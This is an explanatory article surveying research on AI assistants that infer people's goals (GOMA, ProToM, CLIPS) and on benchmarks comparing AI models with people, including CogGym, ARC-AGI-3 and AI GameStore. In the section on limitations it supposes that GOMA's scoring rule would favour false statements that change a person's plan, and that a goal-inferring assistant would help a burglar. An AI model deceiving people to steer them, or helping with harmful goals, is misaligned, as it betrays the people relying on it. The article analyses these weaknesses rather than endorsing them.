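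The two minds therefore need to match only in the details that affect the task. The score is still an approximation, because it measures how much a plan changes rather than how much it improves. A message that sent the person to a different but equally convenient plate would also score well.

Ying and colleagues tested GOMA in VirtualHome and in a version of Overcooked, a cooking game, where the two cooks work in separate rooms and cannot see each other's progress. Hot food cools, so the burger should not be ready long before the chips. With GOMA, a simulated person and the assistant finished 45% faster than the person alone. The total penalty for steps, messages and cold food was 58 with GOMA, compared with 65 for a silent assistant and 72 for one that followed a fixed rule of reporting every finished subtask and regularly asking about progress.

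In VirtualHome the speedup was 56%. The main competitor was CoELA, an LLM-based agent from 2023. When asked for help finding a fork, CoELA would report that it had found one, but it didn't share what it had seen of the other things the person was looking for. Like the GPT-4V result, this comparison involves an earlier generation of models.

Twelve people also tried the assistants in VirtualHome. They worked fastest with GOMA and rated it highest on all four questions, including whether it understood their goal. CoELA inferred goals by the same method as GOMA, but participants did not think it understood them, apparently because it talked only about its own part of the job. A third assistant mentioned objects at random, and people stopped paying attention to it. Each task had only three trials, so the experiment is better evidence of what people find annoying in an assistant than of how much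 time GOMA saves.

### Helping people with separate goals

CLIPS and GOMA assist one person or a team with one goal. *ProToM* (Bortoletto, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead observes two people with different goals and suggests how one might help the other. It can observe the whole environment but can only give advice.

ProToM first infers each person's goal by inverse planning. It then lists the physically possible suggestions, such as passing an ingredient across a counter. For every combination of goals, it simulates how many steps the two people would need with and without each suggestion, and weights the difference by the probability of that combination. For example, suppose passing Bob a tomato would save 6 steps if he is making the tomato dish and waste 4 if he is not. If the probability that he is making it is 0.8, the expected saving is 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 4 = 4 steps.

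ProToM makes its best suggestion only if the suggestion passes two tests. The expected saving must exceed a threshold, which was 2 steps in Overcooked and 0 in the puzzle. The suggestion must also be likely to change what happens, so that ProToM does not tell people to do what they were about to do anyway. ProToM then adds a short explanation based on the other person's probable goal.

Bortoletto and colleagues built the puzzle version on the CLIPS code. They ran 20 puzzle scenarios and 21 Overcooked scenarios with simulated people, and divided each set into cases where help was unnecessary, useful or essential. The AI models chose from the same list of suggestions as ProToM did.

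| Environment and adviser | Both people succeeded | Speedup over no adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle, ProToM | 100% | 52% |
| Puzzle, o3 | 95% | 16% |
| Overcooked, ProToM | 100% | 117% |
| Overcooked, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 20% |
| Overcooked, o4-mini | 90% | 16% |

These models, from 2025, did much better than GPT-4V's results on the same kind of puzzle would suggest, although the task was different. They usually got both people to their goals but gave too much advice, whereas ProToM averaged less than one message per scenario. The simulated people always followed the advice, which favours an adviser whose calculations assume that they will.

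Bortoletto and colleagues therefore also recruited nine pairs of people, who were free to ignore the advice. With ProToM, every pair finished every Overcooked task, and the pairs ignored 5 messages in total. With GPT-4o, they finished 66% of the tasks, ignored 10 messages, and took longer than pairs with no adviser. GPT-4o was not the strongest model available, but the researchers chose it because o3 took an average of 49 seconds per step, too slow for a live game.

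### What "human-compatible" means here

On the Gershman Lab's website, Ying says this research aims to inform the design of "human-compatible cooperative agents" that can work with people and learn alongside them in the real world. The experiments measure compatibility by how much time an assistant saves, how closely its judgments match people's, and whether people find it helpful. In GOMA, "alignment" means only that two agents have the same plan because they share the relevant beliefs. CLIPS takes the idea of value alignment from assistance games, in which a person knows the goal, an assistant has to infer it, and both try to achieve it. Ying appears to have made no public statement on AI risk or governance.

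An assistant can be aligned in either sense and still help someone do harm, because inferring a goal is a different problem from judging whether it is good. The goals in these experiments are gems, meals and household chores, so the experiments don't test that judgment. CLIPS looks for the most efficient way to reach whatever goal it infers. A burglar who asked a robot to open "that window" would get the same help as a homeowner who had lost the keys. A designer could add a penalty for harming others, but would have to decide what counts as harm, because the burglar's behaviour shows only what the burglar wants. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the related point that a stored description of a user's goals doesn't determine how an AI system should help. The system also needs a way to choose which goals are relevant, and to reconsider when new information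 reveals a conflict between them.

Even when the person's goal is harmless, the assistant may have the wrong model of them. Ying and colleagues found in 2023 that someone standing idle for a few extra steps could make the inference less accurate, because the model assumes people act efficiently. CLIPS partly addresses this by treating the person's reliability as unknown, so it can attribute an odd move to carelessness. GOMA and ProToM also consider what the person might believe, which helps them distinguish someone looking for a plate in the wrong place from someone looking for something else. *More Than Irrational* (2025), by other researchers, goes further by having the assistant estimate how a particular person's beliefs are biased. None of these methods helps if the real goal is not on the assistant's list of possible goals. The probabilities of the listed goals still add up to 1, so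 the assistant may become confident that the person wants something they don't.

These models largely leave out deception. CLIPS assumes that an instruction is an honest summary of the speaker's plan, so a person who asked for the blue key to mislead it would probably succeed. GOMA updates its beliefs with what the person reports, whether the report is true, mistaken or a lie. GOMA's robot cannot tell a useful lie itself, because its list of possible messages contains only facts it is nearly certain of. If a designer added false statements to the list, the scoring rule would favour any that changed the person's plan enough.

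ProToM comes closest to dealing with conflicting interests. When two cooks reach for the same tomato, it can suggest that one of them take another. But it adds up both people's steps, so it will advise Alice to take five extra steps if that saves Bob eight, without accounting for whether Alice would agree or whether Bob deserves the help. Its explanations also tell Alice what Bob is probably trying to do. This is useful when the cooks are friendly but could hurt Bob if they were rivals. Bortoletto and colleagues did not test a case where one person's success requires the other's failure. For future work, they propose real-world trials, advice worded to suit what each person believes, and settings where the agents reason about one another.

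## Tests of whether machine intelligence is human-like

Ying usually judges a model of social reasoning by how closely its answers match people's. In 2025 Ying began asking whether AI benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models, properly compare those models with people. Most of the first benchmarks Ying examined covered social judgments, but within a year the work had widened to general intelligence.

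*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes human-level from human-like intelligence. A human-level system gets at least as many answers right as people do, so a pocket calculator is human-level at arithmetic. The calculator is not human-like, because a human-like system makes mistakes similar to people's, is unsure about the same things, and gives answers that vary as they would across a group of people.

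### Comparing AI models' answers with people's

Most benchmarks have one correct answer for each question. Ying and colleagues took 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, morality and theory of mind. They asked 117 people to answer with sliders from 0 to 100 and to rate their confidence. On average, people agreed with the benchmark's answer 69.7% of the time. Agreement ranged from 88% on simple ethical questions to 45% on whether a remark is supportive. For example, the benchmark's answer for "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is "unsupportive", but people rated the remark 69 on average, where 100 means definitely supportive.

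The paper seems to be mistaken in describing the 45% as below chance, because that benchmark has three possible answers and guessing would give about 33%. The 69.7% agreement also does not mean that 30% of the stored answers are wrong. If people split 70 to 30 on every question, even the most popular answer would match only 70% of responses, and the problem would be storing a single answer at all.

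Ying and colleagues recommend using people's own answers as the standard, keeping the full spread of answers across a population, and recording how sure each person is. Recording confidence helps because the spread alone can mislead. For example, a famous photograph of a dress looks blue and black to some people and white and gold to others. Averaging their answers would suggest that everyone is unsure, when nearly everyone is certain.

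They also recommend starting from a theory of the ability being tested. Many theory-of-mind benchmarks test only false beliefs, although one review found 220 tasks and measures of theory of mind in psychology. In the Sally–Anne puzzle, for example, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. AI models have probably seen this puzzle and its answer in training. Finally, they recommend richer tasks that combine several abilities and leave some things ambiguous, as real situations do. They don't intend these recommendations for tasks such as proving theorems, where copying human errors would be harmful.

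CogGym, from September 2026, applies much of this advice on a large scale. Ying is one of more than 50 authors, but not the first author or one of the two senior authors. Wu and colleagues converted 258 experiments from 100 psychology papers into a common format. An AI agent drafted each conversion, and a researcher checked it against the original. The team then tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026, asking each one every question ten times.

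The table gives R², the square of the correlation between a model's average answers and people's. An R² of 0.59 is a correlation of about 0.77. For the last column, the researchers repeatedly split the human participants into two groups, measured how well the groups' averages agreed, and corrected for the groups' smaller size.

| Material | Average model | Best model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | People |
|---|---|---|---|
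| Text | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.92 |

The gap on text is probably smaller than it looks, because both halves of the human sample come from the same original study. When Wu and colleagues reran 15 experiments with 521 new participants, the new averages matched the old ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In three experiments, Gemini was closer to the original participants than the new participants were. The video results understate the gap, because the human figure covers only experiments with enough individual data, and Gemini's R² on those was 0.23.

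One text experiment shows a typical difference between people and models. Participants saw the numbers 15, 39 and 35 from an unknown program and judged whether 41 was likely to come next. Only 18% thought so, apparently because 41, though odd like the others, is not in the teens or thirties. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 answered yes in every run. Models' answers also vary less than people's. Across repeated runs, Gemini's answers had 38% of the human variability, and Claude Opus's had 10%.

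In the 11 experiments that reported accuracy, Wu and colleagues found no sign that models differ from people because they reason better. People scored 0.79 and Gemini 0.73, a difference small enough to be chance. Larger models matched people better, but progress was much slower than on mathematics and coding benchmarks. The tests include no models released since April 2026.

### Learning the rules of a new game

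A model could match people's answers in all these experiments and still fail in an unfamiliar situation. In *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) proposed testing how quickly a machine can build a world model of an environment it has never seen. Their account of this learning resembles Bayesian theory of mind, except that the learner infers hidden rules instead of another person's hidden goal. The prior comes from more general knowledge, such as how objects fall or how platform games usually work, so someone who has played one platform game learns the next one faster.

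In a new game, a player can also choose what to observe, so a good learner plans experiments as well as moves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player thinks there is a 0.5 probability that a lever opens a gate. If it does, the gate will open with probability 0.9 when the player pulls the lever, and if it doesn't, with probability 0.1. If the player pulls the lever and sees the gate open, their belief that the lever works rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. Walking past the lever teaches the player nothing, because the gate would stay closed whether or not the lever works.

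Ying and colleagues want games that hide some of their rules, change them during play, and are still easy for ordinary people to learn. Researchers would have to keep making new games, because a game is no longer novel once models have experience with it. They suggest measuring how many attempts a model needs to reach average human performance, how it explores, and whether it can answer questions about the rules. They acknowledge that whether fast learning requires a world model is an open question. Ying also co-wrote a 2025 paper on how language models evaluate games rather than how they play them.

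One of their example environments was ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, abstract puzzle games that come without instructions. François Chollet of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, co-wrote the proposal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored up to 99.9%. On 96% of levels, it used fewer actions than the median person who completed them. It also kept compact notes on each game's objects and rules, which are an explicit world model. By November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99% and Claude Fable 5.2 98%.

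The best models now learn new rules in ARC-AGI-3 at least as efficiently as people do. The test covers only part of what Ying and colleagues proposed, because its games are turn-based, have fixed rules, and involve no partners or opponents whose beliefs a player must work out. ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of artificial general intelligence.

### AI GameStore

In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) turned from specially designed puzzles to games that people already play. They call the set of all games that people might invent and enjoy the "Multiverse of Human Games". They argue that people design games as simplified versions of real activities, from planning a war to reading a rival's intentions, so playing all of them well would require the full range of human abilities.

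Commercial games are under copyright and run on many systems, so the researchers built their own versions. They collected 7,500 entries from Apple App Store charts in 15 countries and 500 independent games from the Steam store. They kept popular, highly rated games and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge which could work as short games with a numerical score, which left 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new version of each from a description, and an LLM tested and repaired the code. A researcher then played the game and asked for changes, usually in four or five rounds. Each game took about half an hour to make. In a check of ten games, 25 people rated the similarity between the new rules and the original ones at 86 out of 100, compared with 17 for an unrelated game.

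Three of the researchers rated each game from 0 to 5 on how much it requires each of seven abilities: visual processing, coordination in space and time, memory, planning, world-model learning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. A game like *Flappy Bird* mostly requires coordination, while sorting coloured water into tubes requires planning.

For the human comparison, 106 people each played ten of the games for 120 seconds, so each game had about ten or eleven players. Seven VLMs also played, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models are too slow for live play, so the game paused after every second. At each pause, the model received recent screenshots, its own notes and a description of the game, and chose key presses for each fifth of the next second. Two minutes of play took many of the models at least 20 minutes.

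To compare games with different scoring systems, Ying and colleagues set the median human score in each game to 100:

normalised score = 100 × model's score / median human score, limited to between 1 and 10,000

They then took the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores. For example, a model that scores 100, 10 and 1 on three games has a geometric mean of 10, the cube root of 1,000. The arithmetic mean is 37, which would not show how badly the model did on two of the games.

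The best model reached 8.5% of the median human score. Models scored less than 1% of the human median on 30 to 40% of the games and 10 to 30% of it on most of the others. They beat the median person on a few easy games. In the water-sorting game, GPT-5.2 kept attempting a pour that the rules forbid, and in a version of *Angry Birds* it often fired away from the target.

The 8.5% depends partly on the minimum score of 1, which prevents a single zero from reducing the whole result to zero. If a model gets the minimum on 35 games and 8.5 overall, its geometric mean on the other 65 is about 27. If the minimum were 0.1 and the model's true scores on those 35 games were zero, the same play would earn 3.8 overall. The split between games where models fail completely and games where they make progress is therefore more informative than the overall score.

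Models did worst on games that require memory, planning or world-model learning, and their scores fell as games required more abilities at once. Only four of the 100 games mainly test planning, three mainly test world-model learning, and none mainly tests memory. The results therefore show that models had trouble with complicated games, but are weaker evidence about which ability they lacked.

### What the game scores show about general intelligence

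A system could fail at many games and still have general intelligence, even if mastering every human game would be proof of it. An intelligent person who had never used a keyboard might also score close to zero. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AI already has human-level intelligence. Someone who agrees with them could add that human abilities are uneven too, and that nobody is good at every game.

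The best reply is that AI GameStore sets a low bar, because it compares models with the median person, after two minutes, on games made for a mass audience. The disagreement is therefore partly about definitions. These failures count heavily against the models if general intelligence means handling whatever ordinary people find easy. But a model can be bad at *Angry Birds* and still have general intelligence if the term means competence across a wide range of difficult subjects.

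The interface may also have lowered the scores. To check whether slow reactions were a cause, Ying and colleagues looked only at games that need little coordination. The models' scores barely changed, at 5.9 to 8.2% of the human median, so slow reactions probably don't explain most of the gap. This check doesn't rule out visual errors, since the models still had to read screenshots, and GPT-5.2 sometimes mistook a half-full tube for an empty one.

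It also doesn't rule out the way the interface handles memory as an explanation. The models in AI GameStore carried their thinking forward mainly in written notes. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, which also relies on notes, GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7%. Its 99.9% score came from a set-up that preserved its hidden reasoning between steps. Some of the models' apparent memory weakness in AI GameStore may therefore come from the software around them.

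Two minutes of play can show how fast a player picks up a simple game, but not whether they can develop a strategy over weeks. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* describes a stricter standard from Julian Togelius and colleagues, under which an AI must learn a new game from scratch in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested models on the long card game *Earthborne Rangers*. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all since replaced by newer models, performed far below an expert who met 20 of the game's 21 objectives. A detailed strategy guide helped the models meet only 2 to 3.5 more.

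The range of games is narrow as well. Most are casual, all use only a keyboard, and 56 of the 100 mainly test coordination or visual processing. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the collection covers a small part of the Multiverse and plan to add longer games and more social ones. Across the seven models, the AI GameStore ranking also correlated at 0.94 with an index of conventional benchmarks. That suggests the games measure something real, but it weakens the case that they measure what conventional benchmarks miss.

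All seven models are now several generations old. In the paper's newest result, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12.5% on the ten public games using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Opus 4.5 had scored 5.9% on them in the standard interface. Both the model and the software changed, and ten games give only a rough estimate. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that the best models of late 2026 would do much better, at least on the 55 AI GameStore games that involve little time pressure.

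### GameLab

Ying and Tenenbaum's work with Arkadium is for GameLab, a division that sells gameplay data and testing to AI developers. GameLab's *We're helping AI become Real World Ready* lists nearly the same abilities as AI GameStore. In the sponsored GamesBeat article, Ying explained some of the models' failures.

In Block Champ, a puzzle about fitting pieces onto a board, ChatGPT tried the same impossible move 16 times in a row. Ying said this happens because models often fail to keep an accurate picture of the grid and to check whether a piece fits. In a crossword, Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly tried to put a 12-letter answer into a 10-letter space. Ying said that recalling a word that fits the clue and obeying the limits of the grid are separate processes, and that the second is still hard for AI. Models struggle at the card game Gin Rummy, according to Ying, because "they're often rewarded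 for being confident" and so make firm assumptions about things they cannot know.

The company's own scores, which Arkadium (2026) published in June, are more mixed than these examples suggest.

| Measure | People | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gin Rummy, games won | 79.9% | 73.8% | 44.0% |
| Block Champ, average score | 1,397 | 899 | 211 |
| Crosswords solved | – | 98% | 68% |
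| Crossword time | 9 min 44 s | 23 min 35 s | 32 min 53 s |

GPT-5.5 solved nearly every crossword, although it took more than twice as long as people. So when Ying described making answers fit the grid as a general limit of AI, at least one model could already do it. At Gin Rummy, GPT-5.5's win rate was close to that of people. Arkadium also rated people at 1843 and GPT-5.5 at 1702 on the Elo scale, which estimates strength from results against rated opponents. Under the usual Elo formula, the average person would beat GPT-5.5 in about 69% of games.

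Overconfidence may explain some of the losses at Gin Rummy, but a player can also lose by forgetting which cards are gone, and win rates alone cannot distinguish the two causes. Win rates also depend on the opponents. In an earlier table on GameLab's *AI Model Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.6 won 86.3% of 80 games against unnamed opponents, a higher rate than people achieved in June.
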